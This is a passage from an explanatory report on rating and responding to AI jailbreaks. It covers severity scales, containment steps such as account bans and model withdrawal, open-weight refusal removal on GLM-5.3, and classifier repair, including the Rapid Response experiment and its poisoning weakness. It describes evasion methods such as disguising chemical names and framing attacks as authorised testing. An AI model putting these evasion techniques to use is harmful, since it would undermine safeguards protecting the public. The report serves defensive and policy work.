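Mitchell describes two of Anthropic's examples, which lie at opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off the model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web form), of the kind found in common tutorials, is rated CJS-0. Anthropic already uses the scale to assess reports it receives through HackerOne, a vulnerability-reporting platform, according to El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026).

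### Log4Shell at two dates

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a logging library that many Java programs use. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on affected machines. Anthropic considers a hypothetical jailbreak that gets an AI model to find this flaw, and rates the jailbreak at different times.

A jailbreak that let an attacker find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have a high capability gain, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw then. If the technique worked only on this flaw, it would score 0 for breadth, which would lower its total. An assessor could still treat the jailbreak as an emergency, because Anthropic's first example of a reason to raise the severity level is a hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software.

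Today the same jailbreak would produce the same output, but every scanner detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is therefore zero, so scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The rating has fallen because the baseline (what attackers can already do without the jailbreak) has changed.

This doesn't conflict with the rule against lowering a level, which limits what an assessor can do with the total from a single assessment. A later assessment is based on the tools available at that time. A rating therefore needs a date, and a response plan needs to state when to rate an open jailbreak again.

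The Log4Shell example is persuasive, but it combines two changes. After December 2021, attackers had other ways to find the flaw, and defenders had a patch and scanners. Only the patch and scanners made people safer, but the attackers' new options would have been enough on their own to bring the capability gain to zero. Because the two changes came together, it doesn't matter which of them the score tracks for Log4Shell. The difference matters a great deal when the attackers' other option is a rival AI model with poor safeguards.

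### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which it hopes will become a standard across developers. It has four axes much like Anthropic's, but scores each from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each axis:

| Axis | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
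|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as the model without its safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack |
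| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of computing, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope make up a jailbreak's severity score, and the two measures of ease make up its likelihood score. The two scores add up to a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain, which the Forum treats as the most important axis, sets both a floor and a ceiling for the others.

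Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to help knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Attackers can already buy this as a service on the black market, or ask a model with fewer safeguards, so the capability gain is 0. The score would be higher if the jailbroken model could mount a better attack than the ones for sale. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of 0 can still be harmful, and the developer should deal with it through its ordinary policies and security ratings.

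On the capability-gain axis, a score of 0 means the jailbroken model is no better than other tools, while a score of 3 means it is as capable as the same model without safeguards. A developer can make the comparison with its own model fairly easily, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. But a jailbreak of a weak model can fit both descriptions, because it may recover everything the model can do and still offer no more than free software. In that case 0 is presumably the right score, since a jailbreak with no gain over other tools doesn't count for much in the Forum's scheme.

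The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks. Developers would use the scores to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. Tom's Hardware finds the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the new version.

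### One jailbreak under both schemes

A hypothetical jailbreak gets a model to write a working exploit for one flaw in a popular brand of office router. No other available tool can produce this exploit, and the jailbroken model performs as well as it would without safeguards. The technique works for nothing else, and an experienced user has to steer the model throughout. A vetted tester with privileged access found the jailbreak after two months of work and told only the developer.

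| Axis | Cyber Jailbreak Severity | Jailbreak Rating Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 3 |
| Breadth, or scope | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of weaponization, or deployment | 0 | 0 |
| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | 0 | 0 |
| Plain sum | 4 | 3 |

If all of Anthropic's axes run to 4, as capability gain does, the plain sum is a quarter of the maximum in both schemes. That looks too low for an exploit that could expose thousands of offices to attack. Under Anthropic's draft, an assessor has to notice this and raise the level by judgement. The Forum's framework treats the high capability gain as a floor, which should keep the final rating up automatically. The Forum's approach is more predictable, and it doesn't depend on a developer choosing to raise the severity rating of its own flaw.

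The jailbreak could instead be a prompt that anyone can copy from a forum and that works immediately on dozens of hacking tasks, but does each of them only slightly better than free tools. On Anthropic's scale, its scores could be 1, 4, 4 and 4, or 13 out of 16. If the assessor decided that the free tools were just as good, the first score and the whole rating would drop to 0. A disagreement over a single point could therefore move the jailbreak from near the top of the scale to the bottom. The Forum's scores would be 1, 3, 3 and 3, but the low capability gain limits the final rating and should keep it modest, so the difference between 0 and 1 matters much less.

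The ceiling could also cause some harmful jailbreaks to be rated too low. Anthropic rates a jailbreak lower if its output helps only novices. This is reasonable for a single attack, because an expert with a better tool can do more damage than a novice. But there are far more novices, and a public prompt that makes thousands of them slightly more competent could do a lot of harm in total. In Anthropic's draft, high scores for breadth and ease can make up for a low capability gain, but a strict ceiling would prevent this.

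### The dispute over the moving baseline

Both schemes reasonably compare the help a jailbreak provides with what is available from other sources. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, blocking it in one model prevents few attacks and deprives defenders of a useful tool. Anthropic applies this argument to finding vulnerabilities. Security researchers have long held that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers, and the US government has taken the same position. Anthropic therefore wants Fable 5 to find and fix any vulnerability that many widely available models could find. But Anthropic intends to block the automatic generation of exploits and the search for complex vulnerabilities that normally only top experts can identify.

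The baseline affects which requests Anthropic has reason to block, as well as the rating. Finding a vulnerability counts as low-risk dual use if other models or tools can already find it, and as high-risk if they can't easily do so. As other models improve, some requests will move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one, and Anthropic will have less reason to block them.

But what other models will help with depends partly on how well their developers guard them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests, and that some of the successful attacks used building blocks a person could find in about fifteen minutes with a simple search. If a jailbroken Grok counts as an available tool, then any jailbreak of Fable 5 that provides no more than Grok can provide scores zero, and Anthropic has no urgent reason to fix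 it.

FAR.AI counted how often the models gave harmful answers, which doesn't show whether those answers were as skilled as a stronger model's. A jailbreak that brought out abilities beyond Grok's would still score above zero. The baseline gives the least protection where several models are about equally capable.

In the worst case, the reasoning becomes circular. Suppose one technique works on three equally capable models, and each developer counts the other two models as available tools. Each developer then finds that the jailbreak adds no capability and leaves it unfixed, although all three could remove the capability by fixing it together. This is plausible, given how widely the Inception jailbreak worked. An assessor can avoid this by excluding from the baseline anything that attackers can get only through the same jailbreak, but neither Anthropic's description of its baseline nor Tom's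 Hardware's description of the Forum's includes such a rule.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the organisation's press release about its tests, points out that attackers can move to another model when one refuses. This supports both sides of the argument. Fixing one model achieves little while another remains vulnerable, but if every developer waits for the others to act first, no model will be fixed.

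The Frontier Model Forum had recognised the problem more than a year before it released its framework. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) compares static baselines with ones that move as other developers release models. A static baseline is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones go ahead. A moving baseline adapts to changing conditions, but it may allow "risk creep", in which each small step looks acceptable next to the last. The Forum called the choice an open question and suggested that developers might settle it by harmonising their practices. Its 2026 framework nevertheless uses a moving baseline, which at least makes the practice uniform.

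0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, pulls the rating in the opposite direction. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out a formula that gives a higher score to a jailbreak that works on more companies' models:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × R + 0.3 × F)

V is the share of vendors affected, and M is the share of models affected. R is the share of harmful subjects to which an attacker can redirect the technique, and F measures how fully the answers provide the prohibited content. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works for 2 of 3 subjects and has an average F of 80%, for a score of 6.95. If the jailbreak turned out to work on all the vendors and models, the score would rise to 8.4, whereas under a moving baseline the same discovery could lower the rating to zero.

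0DIN's approach is useful for deciding which weakness the industry should fix first, while the moving baseline is useful for estimating how much good a developer's own fix would do. Developers need that estimate in an emergency, when they are deciding whether to cut off millions of users. But a developer that uses it to decide whether to fix a jailbreak at all will tend to leave alone the weaknesses its model shares with others.

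A better baseline would distinguish between tools that attackers will always have and those they have only for now. Nobody can recall a published hacking tool or an open-weight model, so it makes sense to count these in full. But a vulnerability in a competitor's hosted model may be fixed within a week. A jailbreak that previously scored zero may then be the best one left, and the developer will have lost several days of work on a fix.

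Raters can also compare attackers' capabilities with defenders'. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), many developers' safety frameworks already look for capabilities that could tip the balance in attackers' favour. On that test, the Log4Shell jailbreak still becomes less serious over time, because defenders can now find and patch the flaw, but a jailbreak doesn't become less serious just because a badly guarded rival model offers the same help.

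### Who does the grading

Anthropic wrote its draft with its partners in Glasswing, a programme that includes Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the Forum's members include most of the same companies. Resilient Cyber compares this to some software vendors' practice of running their own vulnerability scoring systems, and expects it to raise the same doubts about credibility. It would prefer to move the work to a body with broader membership, such as the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and admits the bias. The founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so the move would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

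Anthropic partly addresses this concern by calling its scale an early draft and inviting criticism from academia, civil society and government. Publishing the criteria also improves on bounties where researchers cannot see how the company grades their submissions. Researchers who disagree with a score can now say which axis they think the company misjudged.

Capability gain is the score that matters most, and outsiders still can't easily check it. An assessor needs to know what the jailbroken model can do and what the best alternative can do, but the developer chooses which alternatives to test and has a direct interest in the result. During the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic argued that several less capable models could reproduce the behaviour that had alarmed the government. That argument may well have been correct, but a scale that stops at zero capability gain makes it decisive. It would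 help if a government institute or another independent tester scored capability gain, even if the developer scored the other three axes.

### What a severity score leaves out

CVSS became popular as a common language, and then organisations began using it to decide what to fix first, which it does poorly. Research cited by Resilient Cyber found that relying on CVSS severity alone was no better than picking vulnerabilities at random. The score doesn't reflect whether anybody is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected system. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Using it can give an organisation the same protection with about an eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a decision framework that accounts for more of these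 circumstances.

The jailbreak scales include part of what CVSS lacked, since two of their four axes concern how easily attackers could find and use the technique. But they measure how likely misuse is, not whether it has happened. A response plan can fill this gap by requiring a search of the logs for past misuse before anyone sets the deadline for a fix.

Severity also depends on where the model is deployed. A jailbroken agent with access to a company's servers can do more harm than a jailbroken customer service chatbot, because it can act on a bad answer as well as give one. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the technique alone. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know everywhere customers have installed it, so the developer can only rate what the jailbreak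 makes possible in general. Each customer then has to work out what that rating means for its own systems. Resilient Cyber doubts that most will, because most organisations never did the equivalent work for CVSS.

### Ratings for biological misuse

Anthropic's draft and the Frontier Model Forum's framework both cover only cyber misuse. As of September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page listed several documents on biology, including briefs on safety thresholds, types of safeguards and how much detail to report from safety tests, but none of the titles was about rating jailbreaks.

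0DIN's scheme comes closer. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes additions covering chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation, illicit drugs and copyright violations. Each subject has a module that scores how much prohibited content a model has produced, from 0 to 100, and these scores feed into the overall rating from 0 to 10. Biological jailbreaks can therefore be compared, but by the content they produce rather than the capability an attacker gains. An answer that accurately repeats a dangerous passage from a public textbook could score high even though the attacker could have found the same information in a library.

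The four axes could also apply to biology, but capability gain would be harder to measure. In a day, a tester can run a jailbroken model on a set of hacking tasks and count its successes. To find out whether a model's advice helps someone make a pathogen, researchers would need either slow laboratory trials with harmless substitutes or the opinions of experts, who may disagree.

The case for a moving baseline is also weaker in biology. When many models can find the same software flaw, defenders can use them to find it too, and a patch can protect millions of machines within days. A vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. If many models could explain how to make the same pathogen, the score for capability gain would fall, as it did for Log4Shell, but people would remain as vulnerable as before.

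## Containing the risk before a fix exists

A lasting fix for a serious jailbreak may take weeks, and attackers can keep using the jailbreak until then unless the developer imposes restrictions. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gave the first systematic account of such restrictions. Its approach comes from cybersecurity, where responders treat containment (limiting the damage) and remediation (removing the cause) as separate jobs.

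Suppose somebody is using a model to design a pathogen. The developer can contain the incident by disabling the account, but only if the user hasn't already saved or shared the design elsewhere. If they have, the developer can still limit access to a small group of approved customers, so that nobody else does the same while engineers work on a fix.

### From banned accounts to withdrawal

O'Brien and colleagues describe five groups of measures: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on its capabilities or features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. A developer can combine these measures and tie each one to a severity level in advance. The table lists measures from mildest to most severe. The times are rough estimates for a hosted model whose developer has already built and tested the controls.

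| Interim measure | Time to take effect | Risk it removes | Whom it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban accounts | Seconds if automatic, hours if a person reviews the case | Misuse by attackers the developer has identified | Users banned by mistake |
| Tighten a classifier's threshold | Minutes to hours | Attacks that already look slightly suspicious | People with harmless requests on the same subject |
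| Send risky requests to a weaker model | Minutes to hours | Help that only the stronger model can give | Professionals who need the stronger model |
| Switch off a tool or feature | Minutes to hours | Attacks that depend on it | Customers whose products use it |
| Limit access to vetted users | Hours if a list exists, weeks if not | Misuse by anyone the developer hasn't checked | Everyone who isn't on the list |
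| Withdraw the model | Minutes to hours on the developer's own servers | All further misuse of that model | All users, including those whose products stop working |

Banning accounts works best while only a few people know the jailbreak. Once the prompt is circulating, new accounts replace the banned ones. The developer may not know whom to ban, because many people reach a model through another company's app, and banning that company's account would cut off all its customers. A cap on prompts per hour, which is about as mild a measure, slows a cyberattack that needs hundreds of turns but does little against someone who needs a single answer about chemistry.

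Classifiers typically give each request a score and block those above a threshold, so an engineer can make one stricter by changing a number. For example, suppose a service gets ten million requests a day on a sensitive subject, 100 of them dangerous. At the normal threshold, the classifier catches 80 of the dangerous requests and blocks 10,000 harmless ones. At a stricter threshold, it catches 95 and blocks 100,000 harmless ones. That is 6,000 more harmless requests blocked for each additional dangerous one, which might be acceptable for a weekend. But if the jailbreak works by making dangerous requests look harmless, they get low scores, and the stricter threshold blocks more harmless requests without stopping the attacker. The developer then has to retrain the classifier or temporarily restrict the whole subject.

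Sending risky requests to a weaker model disrupts users less than refusing them, because users still get an answer. If the same jailbreak works on the weaker model, the damage is also limited, because that model is less able to give dangerous help. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic either refuses risky requests to Claude Fable 5 about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity or has a less capable model answer them, and it tells the user which. For requests about building advanced AI, Anthropic at first gave worse answers without telling the user. Researchers were furious, and the company soon dropped the secrecy. If a developer hides an interim measure, a security engineer may act on a worse answer without knowing it is worse, although disclosing the restriction will lead attackers to look for a way around it.

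Switching off a tool, such as web browsing or the ability to run code, makes a jailbroken model less useful for automated attacks. The attacker can still ask for malicious code, but has to run it and report the results back by hand. Some features are harder to remove because products depend on them. Reducing the amount of text a model can take in at once, for example, breaks products that send it long documents.

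Limiting access to vetted users preserves the most valuable uses, but it assumes that attackers can't get into the vetted accounts. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, criminals use a leaked model to produce attacks on another company's filters. That company considers keeping access open for approved customers, but decides that the leaked model is good enough at hacking to break into their accounts, and withdraws its own model from everyone.

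Companies have withdrawn AI systems quickly before. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days. Few customers had built anything on either by then. Claude Fable 5 was just as new when its suspension began. Withdrawing a model becomes harder once other companies have spent a year building products on it. Withdrawing only the newest model may not be enough if older versions have the same weakness.

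By December 2025, twelve developers had published frameworks for managing severe risks, which the AI evaluation nonprofit METR compares in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve included safeguards for deployment, and nine (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI) set conditions for halting it. METR describes these conditions as commitments to stop deploying a model if dangerous capabilities emerge before suitable safeguards are in place. A jailbreak found after release is a different problem, because the developer had already judged its safeguards suitable. None of the nine elements METR compared is a procedure for restricting a model that customers already use.

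Developers have adopted more of the 2023 toolkit than this suggests. Account bans, vetted access and routing to weaker models are now part of normal service, so developers can extend them quickly in an emergency. But this also leaves developers with fewer mild options when a jailbreak gets past these measures.

### What to settle before an emergency

In another scenario in *Deployment corrections*, a newly released model starts giving irrelevant answers between one and two in the morning. (The model is at fault here, but a jailbreak could just as easily come to light at night.) When users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic rule cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers. By five, the security team has concluded that somebody has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the plan and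 shuts the model down without asking anyone.

The team leader can do this only because the company has already granted the authority. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's "Andon cord", which lets any worker on the production line trigger a pause, and the COVID-19 vaccine trials, where either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill. They don't recommend a particular division of authority. Restarting the vaccine trials was slower than pausing them, and AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

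AI developers could copy this asymmetry. One trained person on duty should be able to restrict a model, while restoring it should require a successful test and approval from someone who isn't responsible for sales. To limit the damage from a mistaken shutdown, the order could expire after, say, 12 hours unless an executive confirms it. The person on duty also needs practice, since someone who has never shut down a model will probably hesitate. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training staff on both likely events and rare, severe ones, including kinds that nobody has seen before.

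Contracts can undermine containment if the company's lawyers haven't written them to allow for it. A developer that has promised minimum uptime has a financial reason to restore a dangerous model early. The 2023 framework therefore recommends that contracts list restrictions and withdrawal as permitted actions, with an exception to the uptime guarantee. It also recommends settling refund terms in advance, so that a dispute over money doesn't delay the decision. Developers could share the cost through a mutual insurance fund like those shipowners use, though the fund would need rules to stop careless members from relying on careful ones to cover their losses.

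Customers need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. An older model is the easiest substitute, but the developer should check beforehand whether the jailbreak also works on it. A contract can require customers to maintain a fallback, but some will neglect it anyway. The contract may then protect the developer in court without protecting the people who relied on the service.

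Withdrawing a model is harder when cloud companies run it for the developer or host copies for their own customers, because the developer may not be able to switch those copies off by itself. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep records of who hosts the model and who has its weights, and to require those partners to carry out any restriction the developer orders. Both sides would also agree on who warns whom and who makes which decisions. Without such an agreement, a jailbreak that no longer works on the developer's own service could still work through a reseller.

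The hardest customers to cut off are those whose safety depends on the model, such as an emergency service that uses it to sort calls. The developer can exempt them from a restriction, preferably only for the narrow task they need, and phone them first if it has to withdraw the model completely. It needs to identify them in advance, which can be difficult if they bought access through a reseller. Some uses shouldn't depend on a frontier model at all. O'Brien and colleagues give the extreme example of a decision to launch nuclear weapons, where keeping AI out may be safer than any fallback.

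### Acting on an unconfirmed report

Developers often have to choose a containment measure before they know whether a vulnerability report is true. If they act on a false report, users lose access needlessly, customers may leave for a less cautious competitor, and staff will take the next alarm less seriously. A company known to withdraw models on unverified claims would also attract fake reports. If the report is true and the developer waits, attackers have more time to exploit the vulnerability, and the developer can't take back the answers they obtain.

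A rough calculation shows how the two errors compare. Let *p* be the probability that the report is true, *H* the expected harm per day if it is, *r* the share of that harm that a measure prevents, and *C* the daily cost of the measure. Acting immediately is better than doing nothing if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

Suppose the expected harm is $10 million a day if a vulnerability report is true. A stricter classifier threshold prevents half of it and costs $100,000 a day, so it is worthwhile if the report has more than a 2% chance of being true. Withdrawing the model prevents all of the harm but costs $5 million a day, which is better than doing nothing if the chance is above 50%. Compared with the stricter threshold, however, withdrawal prevents another $5 million of harm at an extra cost of $4.9 million, so the developer should be at least 98% sure the report is true before withdrawing the model.

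If the possible harm is $1 billion a day, which is conceivable for help with a pandemic weapon, the same comparison favours withdrawal at a probability of about 1%. Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely, and a severity rating is only a crude substitute for *H*. Still, the calculation supports the advice in *Deployment corrections* to set a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for shutdown, except where the harm could be enormous. It also shows why mild measures are worth building even if they are imperfect, since without them the developer must either do nothing or withdraw the model.

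The developer can often shorten the period of doubt, because staff can try the prompts the same day if the report includes them. A sensible plan would therefore apply a mild restriction at once and set a deadline for the check, after which the developer either tightens or lifts the restriction. The plan also needs a default for when the deadline passes without an answer, for example because the researcher won't hand over the prompts. If the vulnerability could involve weapons of mass destruction, the default should be to keep or tighten the restriction.

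Some failures do their damage before people can respond. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. To contain an equally fast failure in an AI service, the developer would have to automate the first restriction and accept some false alarms.

### When the weights are public

None of these measures reaches copies of a model that people have already downloaded, as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 demonstrated in September 2026.

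Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, released the model in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had held back the weights for two weeks for safety work and given selected security partners access first. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. An expert they interviewed knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights.

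Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals come with the weights, and users can weaken them. Anthropic did so in tests it published on 29 September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the altered model refused only about 3% of one set of harmful requests and about 2% of another, down from more than 90%. It kept broadly the same scientific ability. Other developers had released their own altered versions within days of the launch.

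Anthropic got the unaltered model to help with a malicious cyber task in 64% of attempts by presenting the task as authorised testing, and in 92% with another simple technique. The altered copy helped every time. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* cautions that these results come from different test conditions, so they don't mean the safeguards fail 100% of the time.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open-weight models look dangerous, but others have reached similar conclusions. In a 17 September assessment, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet and put it about four months behind the best American models. Reuters reported in *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* that the security firm Irregular found the model completed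 3 of 13 complex simulated attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks.

If Z.ai wanted to contain a new jailbreak now, it could use every measure in the table on its own service and even take down the download page, but it couldn't control the copies people already have. In early September, *GLM-5.3*, the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, showed 410,074 downloads in the past month, though many may be repeats, and 37 versions compressed to run on smaller machines. Whoever runs a copy has to handle access, logging and monitoring themselves, as eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* pointed out about the previous model. Attackers won't add these safeguards, though responsible companies may do it well.

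The cost of running and altering the model provides some protection against casual attackers, but a criminal gang could easily pay it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* estimates that running the full model takes eight high-end chips, which rent for about $30 an hour. Generating 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) would cost $8,422 and take eleven and a half days. Anthropic estimated that altering the model would cost about another $4,400, a figure that Tom's Hardware gives for the smaller Flash version.

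O'Brien and colleagues note that most large AI systems run on cloud companies' computers, so these companies could help to detect a harmful deployment, identify who is behind it and shut it down. This is the main form of containment left after a release, but it doesn't work against anyone who runs the model on their own hardware.

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the UK AI Security Institute calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" but also sees benefits, because users can keep their data private and no provider can change the model or shut it down. This means that no provider can suddenly withdraw the model from the emergency service that depends on it, or from attackers.

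A developer deciding whether to release weights therefore can't rely on a response plan to make up for safeguards that turn out to be weak. It should test the model with its refusals removed, since altered copies will probably appear within days, and release the weights only if the risk from those copies is acceptable. GLM-5.3 would have been a difficult case. It achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 4% of Anthropic's internal test tasks, compared with 6% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offers only to selected users. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero, so the release gave attackers a capability they couldn't download before.

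Later training can also change the risk from weights that are already public. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to further training. During that training, the model's cyber skills grew faster than the company expected. Others could try to improve a downloaded model this way, though few have Z.ai's expertise and computing power. Testing a model only at release can miss this risk, so the developer also needs to estimate how much skilled people could improve the model.

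Delaying the release of the weights is the only interim measure that works for an open-weight model. While the model is available only as a hosted service, the developer can see how people misuse it, and defenders can use it to find and patch software flaws. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview under restricted access. Z.ai's two-week delay let its partners start the same work, but many organisations take longer than that to install a patch.

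## Building a fix and checking that it works

For a hosted model, interim measures give the developer time to build a lasting fix, usually by training a classifier or a model on examples of the attack. The developer then has to check whether the trained system recognises the attack itself or only the wording of the examples.

### From the report to the release

Staff start by running the reported prompt on the same version of the model with the same settings. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so they need to run it many times and record how often the jailbreak works. If it works one time in ten, then ten failures in a row after the fix are weak evidence that the fix worked, because the same thing would happen 35% of the time if nothing had changed. It takes 29 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

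Next, the response team finds out which safeguard failed. This may take only minutes if the logs record the score that each classifier gave the conversation. A score just below the threshold suggests that the classifier partly detected the attack and needs a small adjustment, while a score near zero means that it didn't detect the attack at all and needs new training examples.

Sometimes more training examples won't help much, because the classifier's input lacks the context it needs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic, which had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Attackers got the model to replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, such as food flavourings, and the answer classifier passed the results because it checked them without the requests. Anthropic's remedy was a classifier that reads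 both together.

Developers usually repair a classifier before they change the main model. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so its safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks. Anthropic recently took the quicker route for Claude Fable 5 by training a new classifier. Probes, which are very simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, cost even less. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a developer can retrain them quickly but generally has to do so for every new version of the model. Probes can also fail on unfamiliar input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly on very long ones, and that training them on long prompts cost more than ten times as much.

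A developer can also attach a small trained add-on to the model without changing the rest of it. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports that one such patch cut the success rate of jailbreaks to zero. But the test drew on a single earlier line of jailbreak research, so it doesn't show how well the patch would work against other techniques.

Whichever part they change, the engineers need far more examples than the report contains. They generate variants of the attack, along with harmless requests that look like it, and retrain on both. After testing, a cautious developer runs the new classifier in "shadow" mode, where it scores live traffic but blocks nothing. The developer then switches it on for a small share of users before everyone else, and keeps the old version ready in case something goes wrong. The interim restriction should stay until the fix covers all traffic, including traffic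 to any copies of the model that cloud companies run. Staff then watch for reworded versions of the attack, since whoever found the first one will probably try again.

### The Rapid Response experiment

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reported the founding experiment on this kind of repair. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, had seen other teams' best defences fail within hours of publication. They proposed that developers learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, rather than count on a defence that resists everything.

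They tested this on GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 2, a classifier that reads each prompt before the model does, protected all three. The attacks used six known techniques: rewording a request repeatedly, hiding it inside another task, encoding it, changing the model's instructions, filling the prompt with examples of compliance, and steering a long conversation towards a forbidden subject.

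For each technique, the researchers prepared one test set that used the same form of the attack and another that used an altered form, such as a different code or a different kind of document around the request. The altered set imitated an attacker who adapts an old jailbreak to get past a new defence. None of the harmful requests in the test sets appeared in the examples, so a defence couldn't do well by memorising the examples.

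All five defences compared in the paper relied on what the researchers call jailbreak proliferation. A language model read an observed jailbreak, summarised its strategy and wrote new prompts in the same style for other harmful requests. The researchers generated 1,000 of these prompts for each jailbreak technique.

| Method | What it does with the examples | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Guard Fine-tuning | Retrains the classifier on the jailbreaks, their variants and harmless prompts | Best on both the same and the altered attacks |
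| Regex | Has a language model write text patterns that match the jailbreaks | Strong on the same attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Embedding | Converts prompts into lists of numbers and trains a simple classifier on them | Also much weaker on altered attacks |
| Guard Few-shot | Shows the classifier the five known jailbreaks most similar to each new prompt | Lost less on altered attacks than Regex and Embedding did |
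| Defense Prompt | Adds a reminder of the model's principles to the user's prompt | Gained little from extra variants |

On average across the models, retraining the classifier with one example of each technique cut the success rate of the same attacks by 99.6% and of the altered ones by 93.6%. About 4 of every 1,000 attacks that used to work would still succeed, or about 64 if the attacker had altered the technique.

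The generated variants account for much of this. When the researchers retrained the classifier on only the observed examples, repeated to fill out the training set, 12% of all attacks still succeeded. With 1,000 variants per technique, about 1.3% did. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, though less consistently.

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts, and retraining increased refusals the least. Retraining may do worse on other prompts, because the harmless prompts in the training set and the test both came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues suspect that the classifier partly adapted to that collection.

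The experiment's largest omission is detection, since it begins after somebody has noticed the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a later review can pick out the harmful answers, even if nothing could stop them while the model was writing. In practice, monitoring is most likely to miss the jailbreaks that work. If nobody notices one for two months, the developer can't generate variants or retrain anything during that time, and a 99.6% reduction afterwards doesn't help people attackers have already harmed.

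The altered attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker would probe the repaired classifier, see what it now blocked and adjust. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew how the defence worked might find attacks that exploit it. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can slip tampered examples into the retraining data. This is a practical concern because, they say, Anthropic uses Rapid Response in the safeguards for some of its deployed models.

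### Classifiers that change after release

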